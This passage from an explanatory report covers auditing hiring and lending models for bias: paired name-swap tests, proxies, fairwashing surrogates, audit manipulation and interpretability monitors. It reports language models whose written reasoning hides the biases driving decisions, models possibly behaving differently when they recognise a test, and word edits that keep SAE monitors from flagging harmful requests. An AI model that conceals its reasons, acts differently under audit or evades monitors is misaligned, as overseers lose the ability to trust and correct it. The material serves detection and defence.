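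Another 1,000 applicants would give a slightly different gap, so the company also needs a confidence interval. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two pass rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the group sizes, the usual 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

which comes to 8 ± 5.4 points, or from 2.6 to 13.4. Chance alone is an unlikely cause of this gap, but its true size is quite uncertain.

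The gap also doesn't show why the model passed more men. Perhaps the men had more relevant experience. To find out whether signs of gender affect the decision directly, an auditor can make two copies of every application, identical except that one has a man's name and pronouns and the other a woman's. The model then judges both copies:

| | Passes with a woman's name | Fails with a woman's name |
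|---|---|---|
| **Passes with a man's name** | 230 | 42 |
| **Fails with a man's name** | 18 | 710 |

In 940 pairs, the name made no difference. The evidence comes from the other 60, which statisticians call discordant pairs. Men's names won 42 of these and women's names 18, so the paired gap is (42 − 18)/1,000 = 2.4 points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could easily be chance:

χ² = (|42 − 18| − 1)² / (42 + 18) = 8.8

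If names had no systematic effect, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% interval for the paired gap, 0.9 to 3.9 points, is much narrower than the first interval because the test compares each application with itself, which removes differences between applicants.

Some of the 60 decisions may have changed only because of noise between runs. The auditor can estimate this noise by submitting identical copies, and Keita and colleagues included a small check of this kind.

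Gao and colleagues ran the paired test on 14 language models, giving each 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in whether their name was typically White or typically Black. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. An employer therefore can't assume that a new model has the bias found in an old one, or even that any bias it has favours the same group.

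The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model to decide. In Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, most of the later models favoured women. Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates, and all five models they tested gave men higher average figures, by 1.0 to 2.8%. The two studies also signalled gender differently. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, Keita and colleagues described the male versions of the candidate in words such as "decisive" and the female versions in words such as "empathetic". Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An employer that uses one model both to choose candidates and to suggest their pay should test both outputs.

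### How an accurate explanation can leave out the bias

In the invented screen, names and pronouns account for only 2.4 points, so most of the 8-point gap must come from something else in the applications. Suppose the company now deletes names and pronouns, and the revised model relies heavily on whether an applicant has worked without a break for the past five years:

| | No career break | Career break | All |
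|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 140 of 400 pass | 10 of 100 pass | 150 of 500 pass |
| Women | 84 of 240 pass | 26 of 260 pass | 110 of 500 pass |

The model passes 35% of applicants without a career break and 10% of those with one, whether they are men or women. The overall gap between men and women is still 8 percentage points, because 52% of the women and only 20% of the men have had a break. The career break has become a proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected attribute because the two tend to occur together.

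A rejected woman who asks for an explanation might learn that her career break counted against her. That explanation would be accurate, without any fairwashing (choosing a flattering explanation or disguising the model). A monitor that searches explanations for "woman", "female" or "gender" would find nothing. A paired test of names would also find nothing, because the model no longer receives names. Only comparing men's and women's pass rates reveals the gap.

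Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether the job really requires an unbroken record. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) explains that US employment law similarly lets an employer defend a disparity that arises from job-related qualifications, but not one that arises from a stand-in for the group, such as a name or address.

To separate the two, the researchers generated about 60,900 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and places occurred together roughly as they do in real life. Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. For 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, the researchers then estimated how much of the group difference in scores came through education and experience, how much through name and address, and how much through neither.

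In 53 of the 120 cases, both qualifications and proxies contributed. In 6 cases, opposing effects cancelled out. For example, a model might give women 3 points more than equally qualified men, while the women's shorter experience lowers their scores by 3 points. The average scores would be equal, and an auditor who checked only the overall gap would miss the unequal treatment.

With explicit statements of gender and race removed and no photograph included, a person's group still had an effect in 49 of 80 cases beyond what the measured qualifications and proxies explained. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the group from other details and used it. Some of the effect could also come from their coarse measures, which reduced an address to a state and a career to a number of years. They acknowledge that the true amount of bias in these models is unknown, so they could not check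 their estimates against it.

Their method also requires someone to decide which features are legitimate. Popoola and Sheppard similarly argue that one cannot tell from observed decisions whether a model's reasoning is fair without assumptions about what causes what, and that post-hoc explanations therefore cannot certify it as fair.

### Bias that appears under realistic prompts

Several earlier studies found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove gaps by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works only in simple tests. They took information technology résumés from a public collection, varied the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

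With a simple prompt, the four open models tested showed gaps of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the language about diversity, a possible cause, from Meta's description of its culture.

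Small changes to the prompt could remove the bias or bring it back. Three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, the researchers could no longer measure a gap. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer should test the exact prompt it uses and repeat the test whenever someone edits that prompt.

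Karvonen and Marks looked for signs of the bias in the written reasoning by searching for keywords and having GPT-4o review it. Neither method found race or gender given as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable government IT experience, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

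*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that a model's written reasoning does not mention. A language model suggests features that might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style. The system then creates pairs of inputs that differ in that feature, uses McNemar's test to check whether the feature affects decisions, and checks whether the reasoning mentions it when the decision changes. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the rest, it interpreted the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways.

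To test their method against deliberate concealment, the researchers also instructed a model to apply particular biases without mentioning them. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases. In the other six cases, the model that checked the reasoning mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the hidden factor. Paired tests can therefore find most biases of this kind without access to activations. But the method can find only biases that the first model suggests, and it can miss small effects.

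Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing activations. For each layer, they computed the average activation for inputs about each of two groups, such as Black and White people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* that represents race in that layer. They moved every activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the groups along this direction:

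*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose *v*·*u* averages 3 for one group and −1 for the other, so the midpoint is 1. Applications that score 2.6 and −0.4 along this direction both move to 1, so later calculations can no longer use it to tell the groups apart.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models favoured anonymised résumés from candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had computed the race direction from unrelated examples, so the edit's success suggests that the models were inferring race and not only responding to other differences between the colleges, such as prestige.

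The edit reduced scores on a general knowledge test by less than 0.5 points for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Under realistic prompts, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this increase seems large for that explanation. An employer would need to check whether the model had become less selective. An employer that uses a closed commercial model can't make the edit, because doing so requires access to the model's activations.

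### Explanations and latents as bias detectors

Explanations can still help find biased decisions when the protected attribute appears in the text. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* on hate-speech detection models, which may classify a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group.

The researchers first measured the bias in each prediction by changing the group named in the text. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% chance of being toxic, but 50% when "Muslims" is replaced with "Christians" and 60% when it is replaced with "Jews". The average for the other groups is 55%, so the bias is 15 points. The researchers then applied 16 variants of explanation methods that score how much each word contributed to the prediction, and checked whether the words naming a group scored higher when the bias was larger.

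The methods that detected biased predictions most consistently either delete a word and record how the prediction changes, or measure how sensitive the prediction is to the word, ignoring the direction of the effect. Researchers used one sensitivity score to flag the half of 4,000 predictions by the language model Qwen3-4B that relied most on words about race. The average bias was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. When they instead asked Qwen3-4B which predictions were biased, it flagged only 86, and these were less biased on average than the others.

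Most of the best methods also worked on models trained to rely less on words about race, which the researchers did by penalising high explanation scores on those words. Deletion and most sensitivity scores still identified biased predictions. Explanations based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the other words in a text, became much less reliable, particularly when the training penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the explanation method that the developer used in training. The researchers were trying to make the models fairer, so the result is only limited evidence about models trained to mislead.

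Explanations were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked models by how strongly they appeared to rely on words naming a group, then compared the ranking with bias measured on separate test data. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of swapping groups in a few hundred validation examples. That approach ranked the versions of Qwen3-4B perfectly. The researchers suspect that training a model to be fairer also changes how its explanation scores behave, so that scores from two models are not comparable. A buyer choosing between vendors should compare the models' decisions.

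These methods also require a list of words to watch. In the invented hiring screen, the list would contain "woman" and "she", but the model relied on career breaks. An auditor who can query the model can swap a listed word wherever it appears and measure its effect directly. Explanations are most useful for choosing which of many past decisions to examine first.

Reading a model's activations can reveal associations that nobody would think to list. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for SAE latents that predicted from hospital notes whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both versions of Gemma 2 that they tested, the most predictive latent was active on "African American" and also on cocaine use. In the smaller version, it was active on incarceration as well.

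The researchers then strengthened this latent and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models' written explanations never mentioned race. An auditor would have found a reason to investigate in the latents but not in the explanations.

But the latents had little influence on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of a condition. The models' answers differed by the patient's race, yet setting all the latents labelled as racial to zero changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be spread across latents for medical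 concepts. If so, a monitor that checks only the latents labelled as racial could miss the effect of race on a decision.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with directions computed from group averages, which don't depend on anyone having labelled the right latents. Their different models and tasks may also have contributed. They also explored whether SAE latents could predict which models would become biased under realistic prompts. Models whose answers were influenced by more race- or gender-related latents did seem to become more biased. But Karvonen and Marks tested few models and could have analysed the results in many ways, so they drew no firm conclusion.

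### Where direct tests fall short

An auditor comparing pass rates must know which group each applicant belongs to. Yu and colleagues note that real résumé collections usually lack this information for privacy reasons. The auditor can ask applicants to volunteer it, but this helps only if those who answer resemble those who don't. Paired tests avoid the problem because the auditor assigns each résumé's group, but they can miss proxies such as a career break.

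Small groups give very uncertain results. If 40 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority and 10 of them pass, compared with 250 of the other 960, the minority's pass rate is only 1 percentage point lower. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 13 points in the minority's favour to 15 points against it. Ahsan and Wallace limited their study to Black and White patients because the other groups were too small.

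Detecting a small gap takes many decisions, even when the groups are large. At the pass rates in the hiring screen, the company would need about 3,700 men and 3,700 women to estimate the gap to within 2 percentage points. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no bias when they swapped names on 210 résumés for four models. That offers some reassurance about large biases, but if a model judges each résumé once per group, a 2-point gap amounts to about four decisions, which the test could easily miss.

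Paired tests can include as many examples of a small group as the auditor wants, but the examples are useful only if the model recognises the signs of membership. Keita and colleagues tested this by asking four models to identify the group indicated by each résumé in a sample from their study. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time. They gave the intended answer for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A small gap for a group that the model often fails to recognise is weak evidence of equal treatment.

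The gap in pass rates, even when measured accurately, doesn't account for how well each applicant would do the job. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares pass rates only among the qualified members of each group. Employers can seldom calculate it in full, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Popoola and Sheppard also cite proofs that several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when the groups differ in how often their members are qualified. The employer and the auditor should therefore agree on a measure before they see the results.

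A decision-maker may also behave differently during an audit. Lafargue and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced their pollution. A vendor could give the auditor a fairer model than the one its customers use. A language model might also recognise a test without being designed to, and Karvonen and Marks warn that its behaviour alone would then not show whether it is unbiased. Paired inputs can look artificial. For instance, one loan application used by Arcuschin and colleagues combined the name Miguel Garcia with membership of a Hindu organisation. Comparing pass rates in the log of real decisions avoids this problem, because the model made those decisions before the audit began.

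The log helps only if the auditor receives all of it. Lafargue and colleagues show that a company can select a sample of its records that looks representative and passes a fairness test even when the full data fail that test. Someone independent must therefore be able to check the sample against the complete records.

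## Detecting misleading explanations

A company that can choose which records an auditor sees can also choose which explanation to show. That explanation is often a surrogate, a small model trained to imitate the original model's decisions. People can read the rules of a surrogate, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches, even when they can't understand the original. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original.

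*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced its title term for creating a false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as fairness. It showed that an unfair model can have surrogates that agree with most of its decisions but look considerably fairer. Popoola and Sheppard recount that in 2020 other researchers got LIME and SHAP to give harmless-looking explanations for models that discriminated. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) did the same with partial dependence plots, which insurers use to show how a prediction changes with one feature.

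### How much of a gap a surrogate can hide

Suppose a lender's model approves 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. The lender explains the model with a surrogate whose gap is only 0.02. To have a smaller gap, the surrogate must decide some cases differently from the model, and an auditor can work out how many.

Let *a* be the model's approval rate in a group, *s* the surrogate's approval rate, and *d* the share of the group on which the two disagree. Each disagreement adds or removes one approval, so *a* and *s* can't differ by more than *d*. Writing m for men and w for women, the hidden part of the gap is

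(*a*ₘ − *a*_w) − (*s*ₘ − *s*_w) = (*a*ₘ − *s*ₘ) + (*s*_w − *a*_w) ≤ *d*ₘ + *d*_w

A surrogate can therefore understate the gap by at most the sum of its disagreement rates for the two groups. The lender's surrogate understates it by 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so its disagreement rates must total at least 0.18. If the lender also reports 95% fidelity for both men and women, the rates total only 0.10, so at least one of its figures must be false.

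The lender could avoid this contradiction by reporting only the overall fidelity. Suppose women make up 10% of applicants, and the surrogate copies every decision about men. It can cut the gap to 0.02 by approving some women the model rejected, equal to 18% of all female applicants. Its fidelity is then 82% for women but 98.2% overall, which looks excellent. An auditor should therefore ask for the fidelity in each group.

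Experiments confirm that overall fidelity is a poor warning sign. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) describes surrogates less than half as unfair as the models they explained. Their fidelity stayed above 92% on census incomes, 96% on a bank's marketing calls, 81% on criminal records and 90% on credit card defaults. This was only slightly lower than for surrogates not designed to look fair. Fidelity was also similar for people whose data the researchers had not used to build the surrogates.

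The disagreement bound is least useful when the model's own gap is small. The credit card models had gaps of only 2 to 3 percentage points, so hiding half the gap requires disagreement rates that total 1 to 1.5 points. An auditor could easily mistake such a small disagreement for ordinary error.

### Telling manipulation from honest error

An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows each person's group can directly calculate the gap between groups in those decisions. If the surrogate's gap is smaller, the explanation understates the unfairness. But this doesn't show that the company intended to mislead, because surrogates built in good faith are sometimes inaccurate too.

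Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, developed a test called FRAUD-Detect to tell misleading explanations from honest ones. People who suspect discrimination give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor then asks the company for a surrogate and runs it on the same people's data, without needing access to the company's model.

The test compares the surrogate's mistakes in the two groups. An honest surrogate should make similar mistakes about men and women. A manipulated one has to reject extra men or approve extra women to narrow the gap. Two invented surrogates for the lender's model show the difference:

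| | Honest: men | Honest: women | Manipulated: men | Manipulated: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model approves, surrogate approves | 360 of 400 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Model rejects, surrogate approves | 30 of 600 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 12 of 600 (2%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| All approved by the surrogate | 390 | 220 | 312 | 292 |

The honest surrogate has a gap of 17 points and an overall fidelity of 93.5%. The manipulated one has a gap of 2 points and a fidelity of 89.4%, which would not look suspicious on its own. FRAUD-Detect combines the differences between the groups into one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

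*D* = Σ *r*ₘ ln(*r*ₘ / *r*_w)

The sum is over four rates *r*, which are the two percentages in the table and their complements (10% and 95% for the honest surrogate). The honest surrogate has the same rates for men and women, so its *D* is 0. The manipulated surrogate has a *D* of about 0.50. The auditor reports fairwashing if *D* is above a chosen threshold.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this on census income data, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida. They used four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence rose as they made the surrogates look fairer. In one case on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's fairness gap quadrupled the divergence. The divergence could differ by more than 0.6 between honest and manipulated surrogates.

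The researchers also considered a company that knows about the test and looks for the fairest surrogate that will pass it. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, the company could find a surrogate with no gap when the threshold was 0.2, but could only reduce the gap to 0.107 when the threshold was 0.1. The researchers regard this as a robust defence, although the company could still hide half of the unfairness. A lower threshold would let it hide less, but would risk accusing companies whose surrogates are merely inaccurate.

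The researchers also proved that no detector can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a surrogate approves a share *T* of the people whom the model approved and a share *F* of those whom it rejected, with the same rates in both groups. Then

surrogate's gap = (*T* − *F*) × model's gap

For the honest surrogate above, this is (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.20 = 0.17. The other 0.03 disappears without any manipulation, because the surrogate is imperfect. If the model is unfair and the surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in each group, the explanation will understate the unfairness.

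A company could exploit this by deliberately supplying a crude surrogate. If *T* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.20 in both groups, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08 while the divergence stays at zero. The surrogate's fidelity would be only 74%, so the auditor should require fidelity to be high as well as even across groups.

The test also needs enough complainants. If only 20 of them are women whom the model approved, one decision changes one of the rates by 5 percentage points. People who complain may also differ from other applicants, so a surrogate that passes the test on their cases might still mislead about the others.

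### Checking which features matter

LIME and SHAP produce lists of important features. A list makes no decisions to compare with the model's, so an auditor can't calculate its fidelity in the same way. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a check called AXE, which uses only real cases and the model's decisions on them. For each person, AXE takes the feature the explanation ranks highest and finds the other people with the closest values for it. If the model's decisions depend on that feature, its decisions about those people should predict its decision about this person.

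The researchers tested AXE on models that decided by sex or race alone but had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would attribute their decisions to a harmless feature. In the credit data, sex predicted at least 99% of the decisions, and the harmless feature predicted 68 to 69%. AXE ranked the true explanation higher in all ten cases. Two older measures, which change features artificially and record how the prediction changes, were wrong in half of their comparisons. They fail because the altered models behave differently on artificial inputs, which AXE never uses.

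These were easy cases, because each model relied on a single feature. A harmless feature that almost always coincides with sex would predict the decisions almost as well as sex does, and AXE could hardly distinguish the two. In the hiring screen that relied on career breaks, AXE would correctly confirm that career breaks matter but would not show that the rule rejects more women than men.

### When the company gives the auditor different answers

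All these checks assume that the auditor has the model's real decisions, not those of a fairer model used only for the audit. Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, which makes such a switch easier. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied whether an auditor can detect the switch by asking questions to which it already knows the right answers, in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

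The auditor collects a set of cases with correct labels and keeps it private. It sends the company the cases without the labels, then checks whether the answers treat both groups equally and are accurate enough to come from an honest model. A company that changes answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong.

Suppose the auditor sends 500 cases from men and 500 from women, and the company's real model approves 200 men and 100 women. To make the approval rates equal, the company must change at least 100 answers, or 10% of the total. If honest models for this task are wrong on only 2 or 3% of cases, the changes will stand out. But if honest models are wrong on 10 to 20% of cases, a company whose model has an error rate of 10% can change 100 answers and still appear honest.

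The auditor must keep the labels private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. FRAUD-Detect has the same weakness, because a company can run the test on its own surrogate before submitting the surrogate.

The chance of detection depends on how unequal the correct labels are compared with the error the auditor tolerates. If the labels already have equal approval rates, the company's changes can move its answers closer to the labels, and under the proof's assumptions the auditor cannot detect the manipulation. The proof also assumes that an honest company always falls within the tolerated error. In practice, an auditor who sets the tolerance too low will accuse honest companies.

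The researchers simulated audits on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000 reduced the amount a company could hide to zero when the task was to decide whether a person was smiling, but not in the other three settings. Honest models perform similarly on smiling because it is easy to judge, so the auditor can set a strict tolerance. Hiring is probably closer to the harder cases. Experienced recruiters disagree about which applicants deserve an interview, so even collecting correct labels is difficult.

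### Explanations chosen from many candidates

A company may also pick the most convenient of many true explanations, as the lender Bob did with Alice. Hinns and colleagues examined how an auditor's access affects the chance of catching this.

With the complete code, model and random seeds, the auditor can regenerate the candidates and check whether the company reported the best one under its stated rule. Finding a single better candidate is enough to prove that it did not, but proving that no better one exists could require checking every possible candidate, which is rarely practical.

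If any of the random seeds are missing, the auditor must estimate how much the explanations would vary by chance. In the researchers' runs, changing the seed often affected the usual measures of quality more than banning any mention of sensitive features did.

An auditor who has only the explanations can almost never detect whether they are misleading. Hinns and colleagues proved that detection is impossible if the company could have used any model and any method, because every explanation is then consistent with some honest procedure.

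A company's claim about the type of model it uses can sometimes help expose misleading explanations. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear scorecard, which adds up points for income and gender. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, and a rejected man that he would have got it with a lower one. In a linear scorecard, extra income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the two explanations can't both come from the model the bank described. Neither customer would notice the contradiction unless they compared explanations or a journalist collected them.

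Because detection is so limited, the researchers recommend restricting the company's choices in advance. A regulator could specify the explanation method and the random seeds, and set the computing budget in steps rather than minutes, since a faster computer finds more candidates in the same time. Even with these rules, the regulator can't tell which models the company tried and dropped beforehand.

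### What a company can change after the audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can add after an audit. In their setting, the auditor checks the model's decisions on a limited number of cases, and the company can then deploy a different model as long as it gives the same decisions on those cases. Their results concern decisions, but an explanation that an auditor verified before the model was replaced would also become misleading.

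To widen the gap, the company can reject members of the disadvantaged group whom it used to accept and accept members of the favoured group whom it used to reject. Let *N* be the number of people in these two categories, *B* the number of cases that the auditor can check, and *s* the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the company can increase the gap by at least

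(*N* − *B*) / *s*

or by nothing if *B* is larger than *N*. In the hiring screen that passed 150 of 500 men and 110 of 500 women, the two categories are the 350 rejected men and the 110 accepted women, so *N* is 460. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the company can add (460 − 100)/500 = 0.72 to the gap, which would rise from 8 to 80 percentage points. To limit the increase to 5 points, the auditor would have to check 435 of the 1,000 cases and choose every one of them well.

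If an auditor also wants the checked cases to fairly represent the model's overall gap, the protection weakens further, because some checks go to cases the company had no reason to change.

The bound applies to a company with unlimited computing power and a model flexible enough to change any decision without affecting the others. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with simple models and small neural networks, the increases were consistently smaller than the bound. With a simple model on COMPAS, the company could add very little once the auditor checked more than about 50 cases. Real companies probably fall between these results, depending on how flexible their models are.

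The bound also assumes a single audit. A company that raised its gap to 80 points would be easy to catch from a month of its later decisions, because almost every man and almost no woman would pass. Verma and colleagues leave repeated audits and monitoring after deployment for future work. Until someone measures their effect, a certificate from one audit is good evidence about the cases the auditor checked and much weaker evidence about the rest.

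### What carries over to activations

An auditor can check a surrogate by counting how often its decisions match the model's. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reading such as "the password latent is active" has no counterpart in the model's output, so to detect concealment the auditor must compare the reading with something else.

Private test cases carry over most directly. An auditor can keep a set of harmful requests secret and use it to measure the monitor's miss rate. If the company knew the requests, it could adjust the monitor to catch exactly those. The auditor would also need to make sure the company doesn't change the monitor after the test. But the miss rate measures the monitor's general performance and can't show whether someone has concealed one particular request. Three other checks might detect that.

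**Reconstruction error.** If someone's wording pushes the activation into a region that the SAE represents badly, the SAE's reconstruction might be unusually far from the original. This could be a warning even when no latent triggers an alert.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a closely related idea. They gave each input a score:

score = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ ln((1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ)

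Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction, *s* is the typical error in training, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent *i* was active. The second part grows when latents that were rarely active in training are active. A latent active on 1 example in 1,000 gets a weight of about 6.9, and one active on half of them gets a weight of 0.

In a small language model trained on stories without typing errors, putting an error in every word activated nearly 30% more SAE latents. The researchers also report that SAEs flag successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. SAEs can therefore reveal unusual inputs, but a request written to silence a monitor may not produce unusual activations. If it activates only common latents and the SAE reconstructs the activation well, its anomaly score stays low. Innocent users also make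 typing errors, so a high score would often be a false alarm.

The most encouraging results come from models that process both images and text. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained only on a model's internal representations of safe inputs, so that a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach and reports that an attacked input had a higher error than a safe one about 99.9% of the time. But a jailbreak is meant to get a forbidden answer, and an attacker who also wanted to avoid detection would try to keep the error low.

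A low reconstruction error does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has read the activations correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally count as reasonably good, but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the failure isn't universal, but the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed that the other three had failed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two SAEs can both reconstruct a simple kind of activation perfectly using latents that point in almost unrelated directions.

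A missing concept may also change the reconstruction error too little to notice. Suppose an SAE normally leaves 20 to 30% of an activation unexplained, and the password latent accounts for 1%. If that latent fails to activate and nothing replaces it, the unexplained part rises from, say, 24% to 25%, which is well within the normal range.

An auditor could adapt the idea behind FRAUD-Detect by comparing the average error between topics or groups of users. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind between Wikipedia articles and held-out text similar to the training data of some of its SAEs, as a check on the SAEs' general quality. A large difference between, say, résumés that mention women's organisations and those that don't would deserve investigation, though it could arise innocently because an SAE tends to reconstruct activations less well on subjects that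 were rare in its training data. As with surrogates, the auditor would need to know how large the differences usually are when nothing is being concealed.

An edit that changes the result of one interpretability method may not affect another. The one-token edits that Li and colleagues aimed at sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rarely affected their probes. A monitor that raised an alert whenever the SAE and probe disagreed might therefore have caught many of these edits, though the researchers did not test this.

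The comparison should use the two monitors' alerts rather than their individual latents. SAEs often learn different latents even when neither has been tampered with, so an alarm based on mismatched latents would go off constantly. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds, using one SAE's map of how latents influence each other to predict another's. Pairing the latents one to one gave a score of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect, and allowing combinations of latents raised it to 0.57.

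Alerts are easier to compare than explanations. Suppose a probe and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both monitor 10,000 ordinary conversations, and only the probe raises an alert in 100 of them. If someone conceals 20 harmful requests from the SAE but not from the probe, that number rises to 120. The increase might look like chance, but a reviewer could read all 120 conversations and find the 20. The check fails if the same wording keeps both monitors from raising an alert, or if one company built both and left the same concept out of each. Having an auditor train the second monitor independently would reduce the latter risk.

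Someone who searches for a wording that does not trigger a monitor may find one that works only if no word is changed. To test for this, an auditor could have another model paraphrase the request several times, then read the monitored model's activations for each version. If most of the paraphrases trigger an alert but the original does not, the original wording is worth investigating.

Experiments by Li and colleagues indirectly support this, since ordinary synonyms disrupted the reading far less than the edits found by searching. Wordings that disruptive therefore seem uncommon, and a random rewrite might well undo one. But the researchers did not paraphrase the edited texts to see whether the original latents returned.

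The method has practical problems too. Each paraphrase requires another run of the model, so an operator would probably use the method only on a sample of conversations. The rewriting model might remove the harmful part of the request, and the paraphrases would then wrongly support the original reading. An alert on a paraphrase shows only how the model processes that paraphrase, so someone still has to check how it processed the original.

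### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these results measures how often the three checks would expose a request that someone had deliberately concealed from a language model's monitor. The question remains open, but evaluators with access to a model could answer it.

To test a check for concealment, researchers would begin with harmful requests that the monitor flags and the model answers. In a closed test environment, they would search for small edits that stop the monitor from flagging them, and keep only the edited requests that still get a harmful answer. They would also collect ordinary rewordings that the monitor happens to miss. Without these, a check that detects any kind of miss might seem to detect concealment specifically. Such a check would still be useful for finding harm, but it would not provide evidence of intent.

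Next, they would apply each check to the concealed requests, the accidental misses and a large sample of ordinary conversations. To make the results comparable, they would set every check to flag 1% of the ordinary conversations. About 9,500 ordinary conversations are enough to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. With 300 concealed requests, they could measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 4.5 points. They should report results separately by topic, language and user group, because a check that does well on average could still fail for one of them.

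Finally, they would repeat the search with the checks included, so that each edit had to evade both the monitor and the checks. If a check caught 80% of concealed requests in the first round and 60% in the second, it would be worth using even against people who know about it. If its detection rate fell to 1%, the rate at which it flags ordinary conversations, it would offer no protection against such people.

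## Making readings harder to shift

Checks for concealment help only after someone has found a wording that keeps the monitor from flagging the behaviour. Developers can also try to make such wordings rarer by changing the monitor or the model so that small edits affect the reading less. A few of these changes come with a mathematical proof, but only for models far smaller than the ones people most want to monitor. The others are supported only by test results.

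### A limit on how far a reading can move

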